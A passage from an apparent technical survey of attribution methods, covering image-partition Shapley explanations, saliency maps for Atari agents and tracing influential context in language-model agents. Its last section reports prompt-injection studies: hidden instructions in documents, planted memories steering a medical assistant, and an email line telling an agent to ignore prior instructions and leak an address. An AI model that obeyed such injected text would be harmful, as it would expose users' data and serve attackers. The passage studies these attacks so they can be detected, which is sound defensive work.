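The simplest way to build a tree for an image is to ignore the image's content. SHAP's partition explainer splits the image in half along its longer side, then keeps splitting each piece the same way. The resulting rectangles are quick to compute, but they often cut through objects, and isolating an object can take many splits.

Superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels, follow the content more closely. A common algorithm called SLIC forms them by color and position. LIME also uses a segmentation made in advance. But if a region in a fixed segmentation combines part of an object with the background, further computation can't separate them. Even an accurate object detector may not produce a usable tree. Rashid and colleagues point out that the masks from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, can overlap and don't come in nested levels,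 while Owen values require separate groups in a clear hierarchy.

Their own method, ShapBPT, builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{(color range)}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

measured on the merged region. The color term keeps different-looking regions apart, and the area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. The scores then come from the same calculation as in SHAP's partition explainer, so any difference between the two is due to the tree. In a test on 100 images, removing the color term lowered the best overlap with the object by 24.4%, while removing the perimeter lowered it by 3.8%.

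Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with fixed rectangles, LIME and five gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM. They tested the first three methods with 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. The tests used three image classifiers on 574 to 621 photographs from ImageNet-S50, an object detector on 274 images from MS-COCO, a face-attribute model on 400 images from CelebA, and a defect detector on 280 images of hazelnuts. ShapBPT generally had the best scores, and it beat most of the other methods even with 100 runs. For the first classifier, the rectangles did slightly better on one measure, how quickly the model's output rises as one adds the highest-scoring pixels.

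Much of this evidence concerns how closely the highlighted area matches a human-drawn outline. A tree that follows color boundaries has an advantage here because its branches tend to be shaped like objects. Rashid and colleagues argue that the test is fair because it treats every method alike, but equal treatment doesn't remove the advantage. They also tested an artificial model whose output was exactly the share of the object's pixels present, so the outline was the correct answer. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget on this test too. Since that model has no interactions, every tree would eventually give the same scores. The result is good evidence that ShapBPT finds the relevant pixels faster, but it can't show which tree divides an interaction more sensibly.

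Twenty graduate students each ranked four explanations for four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. Only the difference between ShapBPT and the rectangles was significant at the 5% level ($p$ = 0.079 against Grad-CAM and 0.092 against LIME). The students judged how helpful the explanations looked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

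O-Shap uses the model to build the tree. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, first divide the image along detected edges. They then run the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image masked, and merge neighbouring segments with similar outputs. They aim to satisfy what they call the positive $\mathcal{T}$-property. This property requires that if one segment lies inside another from a different level of the tree, and the model assigns the smaller one a positive label for some category, it must do the same for the larger one. For example, if the model labels a dog's face "dog", it must also label every larger segment that contains the face "dog".

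Zhou and colleagues show that fixed rectangles can violate this property, since a larger rectangle may add enough background to change the label. They say SLIC superpixels fail too, but give no separate proof. The log in the driving example also violates the property if a braking score above 2 counts as positive, because $a$ alone scores 4 and the log scores 0. So checking the property can reveal that inputs within a familiar group cancel each other out.

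O-Shap's own trees may not always satisfy it. The proof assumes that the model's output for a merged segment is the average of its outputs for the parts, which is not generally true of neural networks. For example, a model might respond equally to either of two segments alone, but not to both together. O-Shap could then merge the two segments, and the merged segment would have a negative label.

Zhou and colleagues also misdescribe the Owen value. They say it satisfies a "group dummy" rule, by which every feature in a group gets zero if adding the whole group never changes the output. The log is a counterexample, since its fields get 4 and −4. The Owen value guarantees only that their sum is zero. A method that followed the stricter rule would give both fields zero and hide their effects.

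The experiments used five image datasets (brain scans, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-S50, CelebA and PASCAL VOC 2012) and one tabular census dataset. The baselines were SHAP, SHAP with fixed rectangles, Gradient SHAP, Integrated Gradients, h-Shap, and two methods that hide parts of the image, Occlusion and RISE. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy figures only for ImageNet-S50, with a ResNet50 classifier. The table compares O-Shap with its two closest competitors.

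| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (mean IoU) | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Match with the bounding box | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
| F1 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap clearly leads only in overlap with the object, and it does worse than both competitors on bounding boxes. These figures also don't show whether the $\mathcal{T}$-property improves explanations, because they leave out the versions with rectangles and superpixels, which Zhou and colleagues compare with O-Shap only through example heatmaps. Neither paper compares O-Shap with ShapBPT, so it is still unknown whether a tree built from the model's responses gives better scores than one built from color alone.

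## Objects as the groups in an agent's visual input

When an agent receives images, people mostly care about the objects in them. A tree built from colors or from the model's responses may not contain a branch that matches any of these objects. Object saliency finds the objects, masks each one, and records how the agent's output changes. (Researchers call attribution scores "saliency" when they display them as a heatmap over an image.) Researchers developed the method on Atari 2600 games, which have few kinds of objects, each looking much the same whenever it appears.

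### Masking one object at a time

In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) proposed the method for agents that estimate action values and choose the action with the highest value. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as usual. The method computes an object saliency map in four steps.

1. Make a small template picture of each type of object by hand.
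2. Slide each template across the screen and measure how closely the pixels match at every position. A close match counts as an object.
3. Paint over one object, $o$, in the background color. Call the altered screen $s_o$.
4. Run the agent on both screens and compute $w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$, where $a$ is the action it chose on the original screen.

This is component ablation with a fixed baseline. Li and colleagues call an object with a positive score "good" and one with a negative score "bad".

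Li and colleagues illustrated the method by comparing two MsPacman agents. One received the ordinary screen, and the other also received image layers marking where each type of object was. The two agents chose the same action in 98% of 1,000 states from a human player's game. In one of the remaining states, with a ghost just to Pac-Man's left, the first agent moved left. Its map highlighted a pellet on the left but not the ghost. The second agent's map highlighted the ghost, and that agent moved right. Li and colleagues say that examples like this prove that the maps can explain actions. The explanation is plausible, but they did not check whether the first agent would have turned around if the pellet had been somewhere else.

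In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the maps on 40 people. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of MsPacman and judged whether three saliency maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

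The second task was to predict Pac-Man's next move. After each clip, half the participants saw three object saliency maps and the other half saw the three corresponding screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The maps helped in some situations. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets. But the maps didn't show the maze clearly or identify the objects, and no participant saw both the maps and the screenshots, as an overseer normally would.

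### Blurring regions instead of objects

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a method that needs no object detector. It blurs a small round patch of the screen, measures the change in the agent's output, and repeats this across the whole image. If $I$ is the current frame, $A$ is a blurred copy and $M$ is a soft-edged mask around one point, the altered frame is

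$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch's score is half the squared distance between the agent's outputs on $I$ and $I'$, counting the raw scores of all the actions. They computed a second map the same way from the agent's estimate of its return. On their 80 × 80 screens, testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 altered frames. Blurring a ball makes its location uncertain without adding a hard-edged patch that the agent might mistake for something else.

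Greydanus and colleagues' agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, including the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent.

The ball's low score may have other causes. In Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so each reveals roughly where the other is. If the agent could use either, blurring one at a time would change little, as with the redundant radar and camera. The agent also had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurred only the current one. Objects in a video game persist across frames, so a group that covers an object in a single frame may leave most of the information about it in place.

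Greydanus and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by giving agents an input that was certain to be useful. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. Before seeing the maps, 48.4% of 31 students thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the control agent. After seeing them, 25.8% chose the hint-reading agent and 58.1% chose the control agent.

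Object saliency could easily have failed this test, because an overseer who made templates only for the paddle, the ball and the bricks would never have masked the hint pixels. Blurring covers the whole screen, so it can reveal a reliance that nobody thought to look for. However, a blurred patch may contain parts of several objects, and squaring the change discards its sign.

### Scoring the effect on the chosen action

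Both methods can highlight objects that have little to do with the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but both methods give it a high score because removing it makes every move worse. Removing one black pawn doesn't affect the bishop move's value but improves another move. The blurring method highlights this pawn too, because its formula counts changes to all the actions.

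Their alternative is SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The first ingredient of the score is $\Delta p$, the fall in the chosen action's share when an object disappears. A change that affects all actions equally gives $\Delta p = 0$, which removes the white queen. The second ingredient is $K = 1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the shares of the other actions change relative to one another. $K$ is 1 if they keep the same proportions and approaches 0 as they diverge. The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of the two,

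$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

which is low if either is low.

To see what each method measures, suppose a self-driving taxi estimates an expected return of 3 for braking, 1 for coasting and 0 for accelerating, so it brakes. The scene contains a red light, a waiting passenger and a sign showing that the depot is near.

| Object masked | Values of braking, coasting, accelerating | Action | Object saliency | $\Delta p$ | SARFA |
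|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | Brake | | | |
| Depot sign | 1, −1, −2 | Brake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger | 1.1, 1, 0 | Brake | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Red light | 3, 1, 4 | Accelerate | 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Object saliency gives its highest score to the sign, which has no influence on the choice, and zero to the red light, the only object whose removal changes the action. The light matters because it lowers the value of accelerating, but object saliency measures only changes in the value of braking. SARFA corrects the sign's score and most of the error for the light. But it still ranks the light below the passenger, because $K$ penalises objects that affect the other actions unevenly. Puri and colleagues want this penalty so that the map shows why the chosen move works. $\Delta p$ on its own is the better measure for an overseer who asks why the agent chose one action over another.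 SARFA scores also run from 0 to 1, so they can't show that an object counts against the chosen action.

Chess suits this kind of attribution because every piece is already a separate component. Puri and colleagues removed one piece at a time, except when this would make the position illegal, as removing a king would. They then gave 15 puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with or without a map of the program's solution.

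| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object saliency formula | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues write that the object saliency formula was marginally better than no map, but in their results it was much worse. Both older formulas made players less accurate, so a map isn't necessarily harmless. These results measure how well the maps direct people to a correct move, and a map could do that without matching the program's calculations. The same limitation applies to a second test, in which SARFA came closest to the pieces that three expert players had marked as important in 100 puzzles.

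In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared the methods without human judges. They replaced the learned weights in an agent's output layer with random ones, which should change any map that depends on what the agent learned. The blurring method's maps changed little. When they scored only the chosen action instead of all actions, these maps depended much more on the learned weights.

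The researchers also started from a fully obscured screen, revealed the highest-scoring pixels first, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. SARFA generally did best at finding pixels that favored the chosen action over the others. Painting over small squares, which is close to object saliency without the detector, did best at finding pixels that affected the chosen action's value. In MsPacman, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, which indicates how well the game is going but hardly matters for where to turn next. SARFA did not highlight the score in any map they examined.

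These rankings held only when the replacement used by the method matched the one used in the test. On MsPacman, SARFA with black patches scored 1.7 for its effect on the choice of action, the best result of any method, when the test also obscured the screen with black. When the test used random noise instead, the same method scored −0.74, worse than a random map.

### Testing what people conclude from a map

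By 2019 researchers were regularly using saliency maps as evidence of what an agent had learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behavior. Only 3 had further experimental support. Two of these came from a study of object saliency by other researchers, who suspected that an agent was memorising positions in MsPacman. They added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

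Atrey and colleagues argue that many such claims are about concepts, such as "tunnel" or "nearby enemy", while the maps come from changes to pixels. They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what each one changes.

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the whole scene |
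| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the agent's visual input, for example by blurring the ball in Pong without moving it. Masking an object can have a larger effect, because the new image may look like a different but valid state of the game. A fat-hand intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. For instance, erasing an enemy to test whether its distance matters also changes whether an enemy is present.

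The best test of a concept is usually a semantics-preserving intervention. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, it should treat a tunnel in a new place much as it treated the old one. Atrey and colleagues ran such tests with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They computed object saliency, blurring scores and a gradient-based score for each of three claims.

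The first claim came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in a second version also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The tunnel's saliency changed with its position, which should not have happened if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. They measured saliency and not where the agent then sent the ball, so the result shows that the map was poor evidence that the agent aims at the tunnel, but leaves open whether it does.

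The second claim was about the maze game Amidar. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used it to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and ran each version 50 times for up to 1,000 time steps. The agent played worse under all four changes, though to different degrees, while the score's object saliency followed almost the same course as in the original game. The last column shows how closely changes in saliency tracked changes in reward.

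| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

The paper's text calls all but one of these four correlations insignificant, but its appendix lists $p$-values below 0.001 for three of them. The main conclusion still holds, since even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

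In this experiment, object saliency correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, which few people would have guessed, but not how the agent used it. Suppose masking a traffic light lowers the value of braking by 6 when the light is red, and the value of accelerating by 6 when it is green. The light's object saliency is 6 both times, although the agent does opposite things. Masking compares an object with its absence, so the score can stay the same even when the object's content and the behavior it causes change completely. To learn how the agent uses an object's content, an overseer has to vary that content.

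The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, only one of the five enemies had significantly higher object saliency when it was closer. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, so object saliency did not show the pattern they had noticed by eye. Blurring scores rose slightly for closer enemies in normal play, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32, but moving the enemies produced a weak effect for only one of them.

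Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. Their case studies cover one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how often the maps mislead. But the survey found that people rarely checked the claims they based on saliency maps, and two of the three claims in the case studies would have sounded convincing to anyone who had seen only the maps.

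### Agents that receive objects as input

Another approach is to build the grouping into the agent. Object-centric agents receive a description of the objects in a scene instead of the raw image. An overseer can then remove an object by deleting its entry from the description, without finding it in the image. PlanT is one example of such an agent, and Li and colleagues' extra image layers were an early step in the same direction.

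Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested whether such inputs also make agents rely on the right objects. Their method, OCCAM, blacks out everything outside the boxes that surround detected objects. They compared four versions:

- Object masks keep the pixels inside the boxes.
- Binary masks show every box as plain white.
- Class masks give each type of object its own color.
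- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

They also trained one agent on the ordinary grayscale screen and another on a "semantic vector", a list of numbers such as each object's position and size.

An agent that receives objects only as binary masks can't respond to properties the masks omit, such as color. This rules out those properties before any attribution method is run, and it is a stronger guarantee than a low saliency score.

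Blüml and colleagues used altered Atari games to test whether agents rely on particular objects. Ordinary Pong agents tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, so its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is. In the "hidden enemy" version, the opponent is invisible. None of the agents trained on either version. A result of 21 means the agent won every point, and −21 means it lost every point.

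| Input | Normal game | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale screen | 21 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

All six agents look perfect in the normal game. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite found that agents trained on the altered versions do just as well in those versions, so the altered games are not simply harder. The most surprising result comes from the semantic vector, which describes the scene entirely in terms of objects. The agent that received it depended on the wrong object and lost everything. Giving an agent meaningful components therefore doesn't ensure that it uses them as people expect.

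Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked images helped because image-processing networks are biased toward things that are close together, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The results for binary masks and planes varied widely between runs, from about −2 to 20.

Hiding the opponent is the same intervention that object saliency uses, but applied throughout the game and measured by the points won. It shows directly whether the agent can do without the object, whereas a saliency map would show only how one estimate changes at one moment. But it doesn't catch every kind of reliance. The agents with binary masks, class masks and planes won every point against a hidden opponent but still did worse against a lazy one, so the opponent's paddle could mislead them even though they didn't need to see it to win.

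### What a detector leaves out

An object saliency map can score only the objects that the detector finds. Li and colleagues checked template matching on 100 labeled screens from each of five games. Everything it detected was a real object, but it missed 4% of objects in Freeway and BankHeist, 6% in SpaceInvaders, 8% in MsPacman and 12% in Riverraid. If misses were independent, a MsPacman screen with ten objects would have at least one missing from the map more than half the time. A missing object looks the same as an unimportant one unless the map also outlines every object that was scored. Template matching also assumes that objects keep the same appearance, which is reasonable for Atari games but much less so for street scenes.

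Some important parts of a game are background rather than objects. Riverraid takes place on a river, which OCCAM removes as background. The masked agents never saw the river but scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly above the 7,849 scored by the agent that saw the whole screen. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the full-screen agent's score fell to 6,689 and the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had apparently learned the river's usual course by playing. No attribution to their inputs could show this, because those inputs did not include the river.

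An overseer can reduce the first problem by treating everything outside the detected objects as one more group, the background. The objects and the background then partition the input, provided that the objects' boxes don't overlap. If masking the background changes the agent's output, the overseer can blur it patch by patch to look for the parts responsible. In Amidar, this check could have led the overseer to the displayed score even if they had listed only the player and the enemies as objects.

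Another solution is to learn the mask. Zuo, Wang and colleagues object in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) that methods such as blurring alter each part of the image separately, so the highlighted pixels may not form a meaningful object. Their network, VisionMask, is modeled on networks that divide images into objects, and it gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1 for each action. It is trained to highlight pixels that alone make the agent choose the same action, while the remaining pixels leave the agent undecided. In one scene from Super Mario Bros., it highlighted the two plants that Mario was avoiding, while four older methods highlighted most of the screen or unrelated areas.

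VisionMask reproduced the agent's original actions better than the older methods, with an F1 score 30.08% higher on average. This comparison gives VisionMask an advantage, because it was trained to reproduce those actions. The method also doesn't force a mask to follow an object's outline, so an overseer still has to decide what the highlighted pixels represent.

### Properties that belong to no single object

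Agents often need to know how objects are arranged, but one can't mask an arrangement. Suppose two agents play a maze game with one ghost. The first retreats if the ghost is in the left half of the maze, and the second retreats if the ghost is within three squares of the player. Each has a retreat score of 6 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ghost and the player are next to each other in the left half. The table shows how much the retreat score falls after each change.

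| Change | Agent that uses the ghost's location | Agent that uses the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the ghost | 6 | 6 |
| Mask the player | 0 | 6 |
| Move the ghost to the far right | 6 | 6 |
| Move both to the right half, still next to each other | 6 | 0 |

The ghost's object saliency is 6 for both agents. The player's score differs between the agents here, but it doesn't show that distance is the reason. An agent that retreated whenever the ghost and the player were in the same row would have the same two object scores as the second agent, the same interaction of 6 between the ghost and the player, and the same group Shapley value of 3 for each. These scores show that the agent uses the two objects together, but not which relation between them it uses.

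Moving the objects can distinguish the possibilities. The last row changes the location but not the distance, so it is semantics-preserving for a claim about distance. Moving the ghost to another row while keeping it close to the player would separate distance from alignment. Atrey and colleagues similarly moved the tunnel, the ball and the paddle.

The driving example avoids this difficulty because its observation contains the distance $d$ and the closing speed $c$ as numbers. Both describe the relation between the agent's car and the one ahead, and an overseer can replace either without changing the other. In a camera image, no set of pixels contains the distance alone. Masking the car ahead removes the car itself along with its distance and speed, so the overseer would have to redraw the car farther away to test whether the distance matters.

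## Prompts, tools and messages as the groups in a language-model agent's context

A language-model agent reads text and responds with text, which may be an answer for the user or a call to a tool (a function such as a web search). Before each step, a program assembles everything the model will read, called the context, from separate pieces. These pieces can serve as the groups, so no detector is needed, as with PlanT's list of vehicles. The overseer still has to decide how to remove a piece and how to tell whether the agent's behavior has changed, and both are harder with text than with a braking score.

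### What the context contains

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists these parts of an agent's context: general instructions, information about the environment, the results of earlier actions, memories, the tools the model may call, and the outputs of other agents. The context also contains the user's request and usually the agent's earlier reasoning. Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the latest email about a project, and the assistant sends the user's home address to a stranger. The overseer wants to know whether the developer's instructions, the request, a stored memory or the email caused this.

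Scores for single tokens would hardly help. Deleting "not" from "do not share the address" reverses the instruction instead of removing it, and if "share" is deleted, the model can probably guess it from the other words. There are also far too many tokens. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) used stories averaging 18,409 words. One method they tested measured the model's sensitivity to each token and added up the results within each passage. When they hid malicious instructions in long documents, only 5% to 8% of the passages this method selected contained any part of those instructions. They suspect that token-level measurements are too noisy in long contexts.

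### Which tools shaped the response

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats each tool as a group. It runs the agent on the same request with different subsets of its tools and compares each response with the agent's response when it has all of them. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the value $v(S)$ of a subset $S$ is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The method always tests removing each tool on its own, then adds a random sample of the other subsets and estimates Shapley values from the results.

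With 8 tools and half of the other subsets, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256. But if the sampled fraction stays fixed, the number of runs still doubles with each additional tool, so an agent with 20 tools would need more than 500,000. Averaging over random orders takes only 21 runs per order for 20 tools.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. For "Calculate (5+6)\*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions. With four irrelevant tools also available, such as an alarm and a music player, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests.

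In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool, measured in the same way.

The similarity of two responses is also a doubtful measure of behavior. "I sent $100 to account 4417" and "I sent $100 to account 4471" are almost identical, but one may describe a serious mistake. "33" and a paragraph that works out the sum look different but give the same answer. Horovicz suggests that a low score for the calculator on a math question means something is wrong with the agent, but it could also mean that the agent can multiply 11 by 3 without the calculator. For oversight, it is usually better to measure the action itself, such as whether the agent made a payment and to which account.

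Removing a tool removes its result, but it may also lead the agent to choose another tool. A tool the agent never calls can still get a score if its description changes the response. To find out whether a particular search result mattered, an overseer has to leave the search tool available and replace the result. Horovicz lists further limits: AgentSHAP doesn't measure how tools work together, ignores the order in which the agent calls them, and covers only one request and response at a time.

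### Finding the passages behind an output

TracLLM looks for influential passages in a long context, such as a set of retrieved documents. Its basic unit is a passage of about 100 words, and it removes a passage by leaving it out of the context. It then measures the probability that the model would generate the same response from the remaining passages. When the model's probabilities aren't available, it uses BLEU instead, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share.

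The overseer chooses how many passages, $K$, the method should return. The search then works as follows.

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups of neighbouring passages.
2. Score each group, for example with group Shapley values estimated from random orders.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat from step 2 until every group is a single passage.

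With 200 passages, $K = 5$ and 20 random orders, this takes about 1,200 runs of the model, compared with 4,000 for scoring every passage separately. The runs also get shorter because the discarded passages are no longer in the context.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times at random places in each document. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one of three datasets. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained part of a malicious instruction, and recall is the share of all such passages that the method selected.

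| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out fails because the five copies are redundant, like the radar and camera, so removing one leaves four others with the same effect. Testing each passage alone does as well as TracLLM because a single copy is enough to mislead the model, and it takes a hundredth of the time.

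That shortcut fails when passages have an effect only in combination. In another test, one inserted text gave Bob's favorite phrase and a second told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Neither text works without the other, just as the driving agent doesn't brake for the car without the light. Testing each passage on its own found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

Wang and colleagues changed the Shapley calculation to make such pairs stand out. Their method, TracLLM, averages only the largest 20% of the changes that a group makes when added in different orders. If two texts are both necessary, each has a Shapley value of half the effect but can have a TracLLM score equal to the whole effect. TracLLM also scores each passage in three ways (alone, leave-one-out and Shapley) and keeps the highest score. These scores are useful for ranking passages, but they no longer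 add up to the output, and they don't show which passages made the response less likely.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search with ordinary Shapley values finds every responsible passage if the output requires all of them or if any one of them is enough. The proof requires $K$ to be at least the number of responsible passages. Effects can't cancel in either case. When effects do cancel, the search, like h-Shap, can discard a group such as the driving agent's log without testing its members. An attacker can't easily cause this by adding a harmless passage, but a passage that opposes the malicious one could cause it if the two fell into the same group.

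The test closest to an agent used a medical-records assistant that reads 50 past experiences from its memory. Attackers had planted three of them. Depending on the attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 74% to 93% of cases. After the researchers removed the five experiences that TracLLM selected, the rate fell to at most 7%. This is good evidence of faithfulness because the researchers measured the agent's behavior after the removal, rather than having people judge whether the selection looked right.

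Asking a model which passages it relied on takes much less computation. GPT-4o did this with a precision of 0.88 for false information planted in one set of documents. Its precision fell to 0.50 when the attackers added "Do not cite this passage" to their texts.

### From influential steps to sentences

An agent's context grows as it works, so the order of the components carries information. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use this order in a method they call agentic attribution. They divide the record of a run into observations and actions, each of which is one component: a user message, a thought, a tool call, a tool result or a retrieved memory. They then show the model the record one component at a time and compute how likely it would be to take the action it eventually took. If $C_{\le i}$ is the record up to component $i$ and $a$ is the action, the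 component's score is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1})$$

This needs one pass of the model per component and no new text, but it does need access to the model's probabilities.

A component's score is the change it makes when it arrives, as in a Shapley calculation, but for only one order. If the driving agent received its features in the order $d, c, l, a, b$, their scores would be 0, 0, 6, 4 and −4. The light would get all the credit for an interaction that depends equally on the car. Qian and colleagues prefer the chronological order because earlier steps cause later ones. The scores are therefore a reasonable account of when the action became likely, but they may give no credit to an earlier component that was equally necessary.

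The second stage scores the sentences inside the highest-scoring components. For each sentence $s$, it adds two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when the sentence is missing, and "hold" is its log-probability given the sentence alone, minus its log-probability given the whole record up to that component. The whole record appears in both with opposite signs, so the sum is

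$$\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

which compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This ranks the sentences in a component exactly as a group Shapley value would if there were only two groups, the sentence and the rest of the record. It therefore gives some credit both to a sentence with a backup and to one that needs others.

Qian and colleagues built eight cases with the model Llama-3.1-70B. One was the assistant that leaked an address after reading an email. The first stage selected the email, and the second selected the sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. In another case, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described earning money with an expensive laptop. An overseer could easily miss this kind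 of influence, since the agent made no obvious error.

Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These figures match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference is probably just two components. Agreement with human readers also measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

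A larger test of the first stage was much less encouraging. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 agent runs and used a language model and human review to label the main cause of one action in each. The step-by-step score ranked this cause first in 36.9% of runs. The rate was 62.1% when the agent carried out the user's task, 34.1% for unsafe actions, and 15.4% when the agent refused an unsafe request.

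Leave-one-out did worse than the step-by-step score on ordinary actions, finding the labeled cause of only 37.2% of them. But it did better on two of the three collections of unsafe actions, where it found 60.2% and 59.7%, compared with 35.1% and 31.2% for the step-by-step score. An overseer investigating a harmful action should therefore probably compute both. The labels are judgments about a finished record, so a method whose results differ from them isn't necessarily wrong.

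### When later steps depend on earlier ones

Scoring a recorded action leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Measuring how a component affected the outcome requires letting the agent continue without it, and the later steps may then change for other reasons. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how badly these changes can distort the scores, using an artificial run of four steps, each with two possible results, 0 and 1.

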